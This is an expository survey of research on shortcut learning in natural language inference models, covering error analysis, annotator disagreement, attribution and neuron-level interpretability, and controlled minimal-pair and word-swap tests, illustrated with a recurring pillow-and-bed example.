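To filter out bad labels, the researchers kept only examples that had several annotations and at least 75% agreement among annotators. Their tool then showed each example beside two sets of neighbours, one with the same label and one with different labels. A feature that the example shares with the second set may have misled the model.

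Chan and colleagues did the reading themselves over several sessions and sorted what they found into categories. One category is semantic relevance, which they use to explain the backpack error. The model may have mistaken a hypothesis that was only related to the premise for a rephrasing of it. In a typical rephrasing from SNLI, the premise is that a man is slicing tomatoes on a dining table, and the hypothesis is that he "prepares tomatoes by slicing them at the table".

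A second category, logical fallacies, covers hypotheses that add a detail. If the premise describes a woman waiting to cross a street and the hypothesis says she is carrying a purse, the pair is neutral because she may or may not have one. A model that learned to answer neutral whenever the hypothesis adds a detail would be wrong when the premise describes a man "wearing only red pants" and the hypothesis says he is wearing a black shirt. RoBERTa-large predicted neutral for this pair, even though the word "only" rules out the shirt.

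These two explanations can conflict. The claim that a backpack is required is also an added detail, so the second explanation predicts neutral for the backpack pair, which would have been correct. Each explanation fits the examples that inspired it, but neither includes a rule for when it applies. Both remain hypotheses about the model until someone writes such a rule and tests it on other examples.

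In a third category, bias, the model predicted that a premise about a wrestler jumping at his competitor entails that two men are wrestling. Some examples were also clearly mislabelled. The hypothesis "a bird was on rocks" appears with two unrelated premises, labelled once as a contradiction and once as an entailment, and should be neutral both times.

The tool also helped its users write new examples. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, generated sentence pairs modelled on a counterexample and four of its neighbours. The user chose the label, checked where the new pair would fall on the data map, and could revise the pair if it was too easy. Chan and colleagues tested another RoBERTa-large model on a small set of these pairs. This model was trained on WaNLI, a dataset written by crowd workers and GPT-3 together. It did very well on several existing robustness tests but labelled only around 30%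 of the new pairs correctly.

The 30% score is about what random guessing would achieve, but it is weak evidence of how often the model fails on ordinary text, because the writers could see which pairs were difficult for one RoBERTa-large model, and the model they tested has the same architecture. Chan and colleagues don't report the number of pairs. If there were 20, a score of 30% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 12% to 54%.

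### Ocean and beach

Li, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Low-Resource Natural Language Inference*, published a case that looks very much like the pillow and bed example. They compared their own model with GenNLI, an earlier model designed to work with little training data, and picked six SNLI test examples that theirs got right and GenNLI got wrong. Four of them are useful here, with the sentences slightly reworded:

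| Premise | Hypothesis | GenNLI's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kids hug each other as they stand in the ocean. | The kids enjoy their day at the beach. | entailment | neutral |
| Some people sit on a fountain's edge. | The fountain is splashing the people who sit there. | entailment | neutral |
| In front of an advertisement, an old man poses with a package. | A man poses in front of an ad. | neutral | entailment |
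| A young family likes the ocean waves washing over their feet. | A family is at the beach. | neutral | entailment |

Li and colleagues attribute the first two errors to identical or closely related words, such as "ocean" and "beach". But the last row contains the same pair, and there GenNLI made the opposite mistake, so the pair doesn't consistently lead it to predict entailment. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues suggest that GenNLI missed the similarity between the sentences because they lack some identical words. This explanation doesn't fit the advertisement example well, since nearly every word of that hypothesis is also in its premise.

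The first row is also a weaker example of the shortcut than it seems. According to SNLI's label for the last row, a family with ocean waves at their feet is at the beach. By that standard, children standing in the ocean are probably at the beach too. The first premise leaves open whether they are enjoying their day there. GenNLI may have made an acceptable inference from "ocean" to "beach" and overlooked "enjoy their day".

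### When an association is an error

Whether an inference from an associated word is a mistake depends on how strictly entailment is defined. Under the strict definition, the pillow pair is not an entailment, because the premise leaves open whether the man is in bed. A looser definition, from an early NLI competition, requires only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". By that standard, some people would call the pair an entailment.

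People also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and a few pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

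If disagreement were just noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by fitting two statistical models to some of the ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several, and checking which better predicted ten held-out ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve. For 20% of pairs, however, a second group of opinions had more than a fifth of the weight, and allowing extra curves generally predicted the held-out ratings at least as well. Asking more people about those pairs would therefore not have produced a consensus.

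More context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a second experiment, people saw two words, two sentences containing them, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. One pair was "boating" and "picnicking", which are associated much as "pillow" and "bed" are. Given only the words, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a larger group with ratings near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral. Longer texts also take more effort, which could raise the variance, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that tiredness wouldn't produce two distinct groups.

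This affects which answers count as model errors. On the 100 SNLI pairs, the majority label from the new ratings, after conversion to three labels, matched the original label 79% of the time. A BERT model scored 89% against the original labels and 83% against the new ones. Part of the difference may come from the new question, which asked how likely the hypothesis was. The model's probabilities don't reliably identify the disputed pairs, because the model was sometimes nearly certain where people were divided.

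Annotators can disagree even when only one answer is reasonable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied phrases like "began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. It attributes its annotators' disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and argues that only one label was typically correct. The same could easily happen with pillows, since an annotator who doesn't think of a sofa or a bus seat will choose entailment, making the same mistake as the model. Researchers still disagree about how to handle such cases, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in NLI.

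A reader therefore needs to write down a standard before looking at any errors. For SNLI, the standard should cover how much to assume a caption leaves out. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) notes that people often treat a caption as a complete description and assume that any prominent object it doesn't mention is absent. But the purse example's label in SNLI is neutral, so the annotators didn't always follow that convention.

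A second person should then label the same examples without seeing the model's answers or the suspected rule. The raw agreement rate between the two readers can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose each reader marks 30 of 100 errors as association errors, and they agree on 84. Chance alone would produce agreement on 58, so their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) is (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62. Disputed examples are worth reporting separately, since a rule that holds only for them is weak evidence of a shortcut.

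### Selective examples and missing base rates

Published examples usually illustrate a conclusion. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025), a study of how models handle grammatical constructions, uses six errors, each from a different construction, to illustrate a model's reliance on surface cues. The examples make the study's quantitative results easier to understand, but six chosen examples can't show what share of the errors have that cause. A fairer presentation would include a random sample of the errors and all the exceptions the reader found.

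Even a random sample of errors doesn't show how often the pattern occurs when the model is right. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 test examples wrong, and associated words appear in 300 of the errors. The table shows two invented possibilities for the 9,000 correct answers.

| Correct answers with associated words | Error rate with associated words | Error rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10% | 10% |
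| 900 | 25% | 8% |

A reader who saw only the errors would find the pattern in 30% of them in both rows. But associated words make no difference to the error rate in the first row and roughly triple it in the second. Reading 100 random errors alongside 100 random correct answers is usually enough to tell such cases apart.

A higher error rate on hypotheses with associated words doesn't prove that the model uses those words. These hypotheses may more often be neutral or add more details, and those features may cause the errors instead. Comparing examples with the same correct label and similar lexical overlap rules out some of these alternatives. A more direct check is to change only the suspected word and see whether the model's answer changes.

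## Finding which words drive a prediction

The simplest way to change a word is to delete it. An attribution score is a number for how much one word contributed to a model's prediction, and the leave-one-out method calculates it by deletion:

score(w) = p(y | input) − p(y | input without w)

Here y is the label the model predicted from the full input. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 for the pillow premise and the hypothesis "A man is in bed", and 0.60 without the word "pillow". The score of "pillow" is then 0.30. All probabilities for the pillow example are invented. Scoring words this way takes one run of the model per word, so researchers often use a faster estimate, the dot product of the word's vector with the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. LIME, which Rajani and colleagues used to check the colour words, also produces one number per word.

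A high score doesn't mean the model misused the word. A model that understood both sentences would also rely on "bed", since the hypothesis is about a bed.

### Two words acting together

Scores for single words can't show whether two words act together. The table gives the probability of entailment in two invented models.

| Words deleted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
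| "pillow" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "bed" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each word scores 0.30 in both models. But in model A the words matter only as a pair, because once either is gone, deleting the other changes nothing. In model B each word contributes 0.30 with or without the other. An interaction score separates the two cases:

interaction(u, v) = p(full input) − p(without u) − p(without v) + p(without both)

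It is 0.30 for model A and zero for model B.

The score depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If a model adds up separate evidence from the two words as log-odds, deleting both would leave a probability of 0.20. The formula would then give −0.10, although the words don't interact. Calculating the score from log-odds avoids this. The method also requires many runs of the model. Scoring every cross-sentence pair takes 135 runs for an average SNLI example, which has fourteen words in the premise and eight in the hypothesis.

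As with word-pair counts, a high score for "pillow" and "bed" is evidence of an association shortcut only if the meaning of the two sentences doesn't justify the answer.

### Hypotheses cut to one word

Deletion also produces unnatural text, which models can respond to strangely. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, left SNLI premises intact and repeatedly deleted the least important words from the hypotheses for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. On average, only 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained.

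In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, although its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. The contradiction depends on "two man", and the premise also contains "dancing", so this result doesn't show that "dancing" drove the original prediction.

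Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless fragments. Cues in SNLI may also contribute. When given 150 of the shortened hypotheses, a model with a different architecture made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time, as one would expect if both had learned the same single-word cues. People's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on shortened entailments, but only from 76% to 61% on contradictions, and it barely changed on neutral examples.

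Training the model further to be less certain about such fragments raised the average remaining length to 2.2 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples. The dancing hypothesis then shrank to "two man dancing", which keeps the words that justify the label.

The study also shows that word scores can be unstable. In a question-answering example, deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. If words contributed separately, deleting one would leave the other scores unchanged.

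### Links between premise and hypothesis

Many networks already calculate attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later representation. These weights may not reliably show which words link the two sentences. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) compared them with words that people had highlighted to explain SNLI entailments and found only a loose match. A simple formula that favours words with vectors similar to those in the other sentence matched the highlights better.

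That formula measures little more than word association. An explanation can therefore look sensible to a person just because it highlights associated words, whether or not the model used them.

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, studied links between phrases directly. Their dataset, SpanEx, has 7,071 examples, of which 3,865 are from SNLI and the rest from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Three annotators saw each example with its correct label. They linked spans (words or phrases) across the two sentences and marked each pair as synonyms, opposites, or a broader and a narrower term. For example, in "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the short spans "running" and "walking" count as opposites. Spans without a partner were called "danglers".

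Annotators who linked the same spans usually agreed on the type of link, with a kappa of 0.86 for short spans in SNLI. Annotators agreed much less on which spans to link. Of 7,437 distinct short-span links in SNLI, all three annotators marked only 831, and 4,046 came from a single annotator. Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard many of these as complementary reasons for the same label.

The scheme has no category for thematic pairs. In the pillow example, "in bed" would probably be a dangler, because nothing in the premise is its synonym, its opposite, or a broader or narrower term. The study therefore tests whether models use relations that can justify a label, and provides little evidence about misleading associations.

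The researchers fine-tuned six models from the BERT and RoBERTa families and ran two main tests on the annotated spans. The first, comprehensiveness, measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when the spans are deleted. The second, sufficiency, measures how much it falls when everything else is deleted, so a lower value is better. The researchers adjusted for the number of words deleted and compared the results with two baselines, one using two random spans and the other pairing one annotated span with a random one.

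Deleting the short spans that matter for the label, such as opposites in a contradiction, had a larger effect than deleting two random spans in every case. The effect was also larger than that of the half-random baseline, except for SNLI entailments. Links that more annotators had marked had more influence on the models' predictions. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models rely on much the same links as people do.

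The exception matters here because a model that treated association as implication would wrongly predict entailment. One likely reason for the exception is that deleting "couch" from the premise and "sofa" from the hypothesis leaves two sentences that still match, while deleting only "couch" removes the premise's support for "sofa".

Comprehensiveness also doesn't measure interaction between words. In the invented table, deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.30 in model A and by 0.60 in model B, so model B gets the higher score even though the words act separately in it. The half-random baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

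Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to find linked spans without annotators. They used an algorithm to group words that were strongly connected by the attention weights between the two sentences. The weights came from one attention head, a component that calculates its own set of weights. Keeping only the top three span pairs preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping only the baseline spans, but deleting the baseline spans had a larger effect. A method like this could suggest "pillow" and "bed" as a pair worth testing, but it wouldn't establish that the pair drove the answer.

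### Neurons that respond to couches

Attribution and interaction scores explain one prediction at a time. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead looked for rules that describe a part of the network across a whole dataset. Their model, trained on SNLI, was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. It turned the two sentences into vectors and passed them, with their product and difference, through two layers of 1,024 neurons each. Mu and Andreas studied the second layer, whose outputs directly determine the label.

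Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 10,000 SNLI validation examples and record when each neuron is active, meaning that its output is above zero. Neurons active on fewer than 500 examples are left out.
2. List simple features of each example. These include whether each of the 2,000 most common words appears in the premise or in the hypothesis, the parts of speech in each sentence, and several levels of lexical overlap.
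3. Find the single features that best match a neuron's activity, keep the ten best, and extend them with AND, OR or NOT. A further operator covers the five words closest in meaning to a given word.
4. Keep the ten best formulas again, and repeat up to a chosen length.

The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (examples where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (examples where at least one of these holds)

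If a neuron is active on 1,000 examples, a formula is true of 600, and 400 are in both groups, the IoU is 400/1,200, or 0.33. A perfect match would score 1.

A high IoU can be misleading for a neuron that is active most of the time. If a neuron is active on 80% of examples and an unrelated formula is true of 80%, their IoU will be about 0.67 by chance. One neuron had an IoU of 0.59, but its formula mostly required a noun in the premise and the absence of a few words, and Mu and Andreas labelled its function "unclear".

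Neuron 133 is easier to interpret. Its formula is true if the hypothesis contains a word close to "couch", or "inside", "home", "indoors" or "eating". The IoU is only 0.20, so the formula describes the neuron's activity only roughly. The neuron's connection weights are +0.088 to contradiction, −0.024 to neutral and −0.125 to entailment. Before scores are converted to probabilities, an activation of 20 would therefore raise the contradiction score by about 4.3 relative to the entailment score, multiplying the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 70.

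Mu and Andreas used this formula to write a misleading example. The model correctly predicted that the premise, in which five women sit around a table doing some crafts, entails the hypothesis "5 women sit around a table". They then added "near a couch" to the hypothesis. The premise doesn't mention a couch, so the correct label became neutral, but the model predicted contradiction.

The direction of this error suggests that the model relied on the word "couch" by itself, not on its association with "table". Adding a different object, such as "near a fence", would show how much of the change was due to "couch" and how much to the extra detail. The published examples are hand-made demonstrations, so they don't show how often such changes succeed.

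Most of the neurons with clear formulas respond to individual words or to word overlap between the sentences. One responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis, and another to verbs such as "sitting" and "sleeping", several of which have high mutual information with contradiction. A few formulas combine words from both sentences. Neuron 870, for example, favours contradiction, and part of its formula requires "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis. It was also strongly active when the premise mentioned a guy and the hypothesis a woman, which its formula doesn't cover.

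The method would almost certainly miss a pair like "pillow" and "bed". If the two words occurred together in five validation examples, a formula for that pair could reach an IoU of at most 0.01, because the neuron must be active on at least 500 examples. The search could also discard both words before combining them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this kind of search doesn't guarantee the best formula.

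With formulas of up to three features, the correlation across neurons between IoU and the model's accuracy when the neuron was active was −0.60, so the model was less accurate when its easily described neurons were active. In an image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas argue that a few words can't settle most inferences, so a neuron that such a formula describes well is probably responding to a spurious pattern. But the correlation doesn't show that these neurons caused the errors, as they might be active on harder examples.

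Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. They add that a model may still have a concept for which no formula was found, since a network can spread a concept across many neurons. Their BiLSTM was already a simple baseline in 2020, and results about its neurons may not apply to transformers, the networks used in BERT and current language models.

### Copying activity between examples

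Changing a network's internal activity gives stronger causal evidence than describing it. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If that part stores particular information, the model's answer should change predictably.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applied this to BERT using the MoNLI dataset, where the hypothesis replaces one premise word with a broader or narrower term, such as "dog" with "animal". About half the examples contain a negation that reverses the label. The paper tested whether BERT stores the relation between the two words and uses it to choose a label, and found that it does so for some subsets of the examples. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*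 (2023) also looked for the identity of the word, because activity that seems to store a relation might only record which word was present.

These experiments come closest to a causal test of word pairs. But every MoNLI pair consists of a broader and a narrower term, so the results don't show whether BERT would treat a pair like "pillow" and "bed" the same way.

Recent work has extended the approach to larger language models. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied negation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, two models whose weights are public. They proposed that the models combine two pieces of information:

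r = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if the premise and hypothesis describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Each p is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. The answer is true if r is +1, false if −1 and unknown if 0. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but leaves "John visited PlaceB" unknown.

Qwen3-8B was 98.9% accurate and Phi-4 Mini 89.4% accurate when a premise listed three events and only one matched the hypothesis. Copying the activity that represented whether the hypothesis was negated produced the predicted answer in at least 88% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Phi-4 Mini, even on the hardest of several control tests.

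For an association shortcut, m is the part to examine. A model with the shortcut might treat resting on a pillow and being in bed as the same event, and set m to 1 when it should be 0. Doan and colleagues used names and defined a match as the same subject, verb and object, so they didn't test for this. Four of the seven models they first considered scored below 60% when the events didn't match, but some of those events shared names, so lexical overlap could explain many of the errors.

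Direct evidence of associations overriding meaning comes from outside NLI. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), models produced sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Their internal scores responded to "cannot", but other attention components favoured the associated word strongly enough to outweigh this effect. Switching off some of those components largely restored the expected preference. The study traces the bias to the models' original training on general text.

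Other recent analyses are less informative about pairs. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) identified the components that let an actor's name determine a text classifier's answer, but a name is a single cue, not a pair. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) strengthened attention heads that process syntax in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. In a single run, this raised accuracy on HANS, an NLI test of misleading word overlap, only from 52.3% to 54.9%.

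Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, could in principle reveal a feature that responds to associated words. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features chosen for being more active on reasoning text were better explained by recurring wording. A feature that is active for "pillow" and "bed" might likewise respond to any text about bedrooms. A researcher could check whether the feature is equally active when both words are in the premise, and whether switching it off changes the model's answer.

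## Changing one word to test a suspected association

A controlled test needs only a model's answers, so it works even when nobody can inspect the model's internals. The simplest version uses a minimal pair, two test items that differ in one word or phrase. Suppose a model answers entailment for the premise "A man rests his head on a pillow" and the hypothesis "A man is in bed", but neutral when "towel" replaces "pillow". The correct answer to both items is neutral, so the first answer is wrong and "pillow" contributed to the error. This doesn't show that the error depended on "pillow" and "bed" together, because the model might lean towards entailment for any hypothesis after a premise about a pillow.

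### Crossing two premise words with two hypothesis words

Replacing the hypothesis word as well separates these explanations. The premise mentions a pillow or a towel, the hypothesis puts the man in bed or in a van, and the researcher tests all four combinations. The correct label is neutral every time, since a man could rest his head on either object in either place. The table gives invented counts of wrong entailment answers, from 200 versions of each item with different people and details. (Most classifiers give the same answer whenever they see the same item, so repeating one sentence adds no information.)

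| Premise word | Hypothesis with "bed" | Hypothesis with "van" |
|---|---|---|
| "pillow" | 110 of 200 (55%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| "towel" | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

interaction = 55 − 15 − 20 + 10 = 30 percentage points

Replacing "towel" with "pillow" raises the rate of entailment answers by 5 percentage points when the hypothesis mentions a van and by 35 when it mentions a bed. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 30 points. The model answered entailment for 55% of the items with both "pillow" and "bed". If the two words had acted separately, the rate would have been about 25%, or 28% if the model adds up evidence as log-odds.

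The standard error of the interaction is √(Σ p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in each cell and n is 200. This comes to 5.6 points, so the true interaction is probably between 19 and 41 points. With only 50 versions per cell, the range would be 8 to 52. The formula treats the cells as independent, but the same 200 settings appear in all four. Calculating an interaction for each setting and averaging the results accounts for this.

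"Desk" would be a poor control word for "pillow", because a man with his head on a desk is presumably not in bed. A model could therefore be right to treat the desk and bed item differently. Choosing control words before seeing any of the model's answers prevents a researcher from picking ones that happen to produce a large interaction.

Results for one word pair support a claim about that pair only. A claim about associated words in general requires testing many pairs, and the number of pairs then matters more than the number of sentences per pair. People should also label the test items, because a model may have learned a looser standard for entailment from the annotators of its training data.

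### Swapping the sentences and changing the correct label

If a model answers entailment for the pillow premise and the bed hypothesis because the words are associated, it should give the same answer when the two sentences are swapped. Both orders are neutral, so both answers would be wrong. With snow and snowman, the swap turns a neutral pair into an entailment, so a model using the shortcut would answer correctly only after the swap.

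In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) applied the swap to a whole test set. They expected a model that understood the sentences to keep its accuracy on contradictions and neutral pairs. They expected its accuracy to drop sharply on entailments, because they scored the swapped pairs against the original labels. The table shows four of their six models. CBOW averages word vectors and ignores word order, and ESIM matches up words across the two sentences. KIM adds information from WordNet, a database of relations between words, to ESIM. ADV learns from extra examples built to expose violations of logical rules.

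| Model | Entailment, before and after | Contradiction, before and after | Neutral, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6%, 8.0% | 74.0%, 58.0% | 65.9%, 58.9% |
| ESIM | 88.4%, 32.4% | 86.1%, 70.1% | 80.1%, 72.0% |
| KIM | 89.5%, 9.5% | 84.5%, 79.6% | 78.1%, 67.5% |
| ADV | 85.4%, 86.0% | 75.1%, 64.6% | 70.5%, 50.7% |

ADV still predicted entailment for 86% of the swapped entailments, which is consistent with matching related words in either direction. But swapping also keeps the words that the two sentences share, so lexical overlap could explain the result equally well.

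A large drop on entailments is weak evidence of understanding, since CBOW had one of the largest drops. Sentence length is a likely reason for its drop, because the swap turns SNLI's longer premises into hypotheses, and long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral. Using test sentences of similar length, like the pillow and bed sentences, reduces this problem.

The assumption that neutral pairs stay neutral when swapped is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues note that "I bought books" leaves open whether "I bought 5 books" is true, but "I bought 5 books" entails "I bought books." Accuracy fell by similar amounts on neutral pairs and contradictions, which they take as evidence that most neutral labels survive the swap. However, those drops could have different causes, and SNLI's neutral hypotheses often just add a detail to the premise, as "5" does here. Someone needs to relabel the swapped pairs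 before treating the model's answers as errors.

Another check keeps the word pair and changes the correct label. For example, "A man in a bus seat rests his head on a pillow" contradicts "A man is in bed". If a model that failed the neutral item now answers contradiction, the association influences it mainly when the premise doesn't say whether the man is in bed. If it still answers entailment, the association may be overriding direct evidence. Replacing "pillow" with "towel" in the bus item shows whether the word "pillow" is responsible. A premise that entails the hypothesis is less useful here, because the shortcut would also produce the correct answer.

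### One-word replacements in SNLI

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and created each hypothesis by replacing one word, or occasionally a short phrase. Synonyms and broader terms were meant to produce entailments, while opposites and mutually exclusive terms from the same category were meant to produce contradictions. For example, a premise that a man is holding a saxophone contradicts a hypothesis that he is holding an electric guitar, because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a model's errors.

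Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 items remained. The items are easy for people, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set. They were much harder for the models of the time, all trained on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-stacked encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
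| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rule | not tested | 85.8% |

Decomposable attention compares matched words across the two sentences and combines the results. The residual-stacked encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately. The WordNet rule uses only the two words that differ. It predicts entailment if they are synonyms or the hypothesis word is broader than the premise word, contradiction if they are opposites or closely related members of a category, and neutral if the hypothesis word is narrower.

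Of the items behind these totals, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral, so always answering contradiction would score 87.4%, more than anything in the table. The scores therefore mostly measure whether a model can detect that two similar words exclude each other. ESIM was right on 99.7% of the synonym items, but Glockner and colleagues attribute the neural models' success there to lexical overlap. A model that answers entailment whenever two sentences are nearly identical will get the synonyms right and the contradictions wrong.

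Two further analyses suggest that the particular words also mattered. For each contradiction item, Glockner and colleagues counted the contradictions in the training data with the same word in the premise and the same replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
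| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM seems to have learned many of these contradictions pair by pair. That would explain why it scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in captions, but 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. ESIM could score highly on frequent pairs either by understanding that the words exclude each other or by merely learning that the pair predicts contradiction, so these high scores can't distinguish between the two.

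The other analysis grouped contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Decomposable attention was right on 46.2% of contradictions with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but its accuracy fell steadily to 20.2% for those above 0.9. This model doesn't adjust its word vectors during training, so training can't move the vector for "Mexico" away from the one for "Peru".

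The similarity trend is the most relevant result for the association shortcut, because words with similar vectors tend to appear in similar contexts. Lexical overlap can't easily explain the trend, since overlap is almost complete in every item. But the analysis didn't hold training frequency constant, so rarer pairs may account for part of it. Most of the word pairs are mutually exclusive alternatives, such as two countries, and only 47 items are neutral, so the test set provides little evidence about thematic pairs such as pillow and bed.

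Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, reported 65.1% for their own network and 65.6% for an earlier one called InferSent. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, reported much higher scores for BERT, with 92.2% for BERT-base and 94.2% for BERT-large, about the level of the human estimate. They attribute these scores to BERT's earlier training on a large body of general text.

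The comparison with ESIM's 65.6% is slightly unfair, because Chien and Kalita trained BERT on MultiNLI. ESIM reached 74.9% when Glockner and colleagues trained it on both SNLI and MultiNLI, so the training data probably explains some, but not most, of the gap. BERT-base also scores only about five points higher than always answering contradiction would, and Chien and Kalita give no breakdown by label. Still, the 2018 failures don't show how newer models handle these items.

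### When a word pair's usual label is wrong

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a word pair from reliance on its polarity, the label the pair appears with most often in training. They tested ESIM, decomposable attention and a simpler network called a conditional encoder. They took contradictions from SNLI's training set that contained a pair of opposites and swapped the two words, as in the earlier sunset and sunrise example. The swap leaves the correct label unchanged.

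ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%, decomposable attention stayed at 94.6%, and the conditional encoder fell from 82.0% to 73.2%. The first two results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. A rule that used only the polarity of the swapped pair would score 89%, because most of these pairs also occur in the reverse order in training, usually in contradictions.

The more informative cases are the 40 of the 620 swapped items where polarity doesn't give the answer because the pair never occurs in that order in the training data. ESIM got 60% of these right, decomposable attention 50% and the conditional encoder 40%. Forty items is a small sample, so ESIM's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, but even 74% is far below its overall score.

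This experiment gives weaker evidence for polarity itself. Decomposable attention was right on 98.5% of the items where the pair usually meant contradiction, and on 21 of the 26 where it usually meant neutral. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues report 63.7% accuracy on all items where polarity and label disagree, but these include the 40 unseen pairs. Without them, the model got 24 of 29 right.

The result was clearer in a second experiment, in which Sanchez Carmona and colleagues copied one sentence into both positions, so that the premise and hypothesis differed only in the pair of opposites. For pairs in their original order whose polarity was not contradiction, ESIM's accuracy was 90% on the original SNLI sentences and 40% on the copied ones, while decomposable attention's fell from 90% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the models fall back on the pair's most frequent label when nothing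 else separates the sentences. However, the original sentences came from the training set, so the models may have memorised those answers.

The researchers also made small edits that did change the correct label. When they replaced one of the opposites with a word related to the other, as in the "elderly" and "aged" example, about half of the contradictions were no longer contradictions. ESIM labeled 55% of one set of these changed items correctly, and in 100 of its 131 errors it gave the same answer as it had for the original item.

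Swapping broader and narrower terms, such as "bridge" and "footbridge", caused a similar problem. The correct label changed in about 42% of cases, and ESIM scored 31.5% on those cases, slightly below chance. A model would make such errors if it recognised that the two words were related but ignored which was broader, or if it ignored small edits in general. Unseen pairs were no harder than familiar ones here, perhaps because word vectors already contain some information about which terms are broader.

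### Searching for shortcuts automatically

In these studies, researchers decided in advance which kinds of word pair to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the choice as well. Their system, published in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, reads batches of MultiNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
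2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. The system removes duplicates and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample. This reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. The system checks whether a trained classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If the associated label's probability then falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

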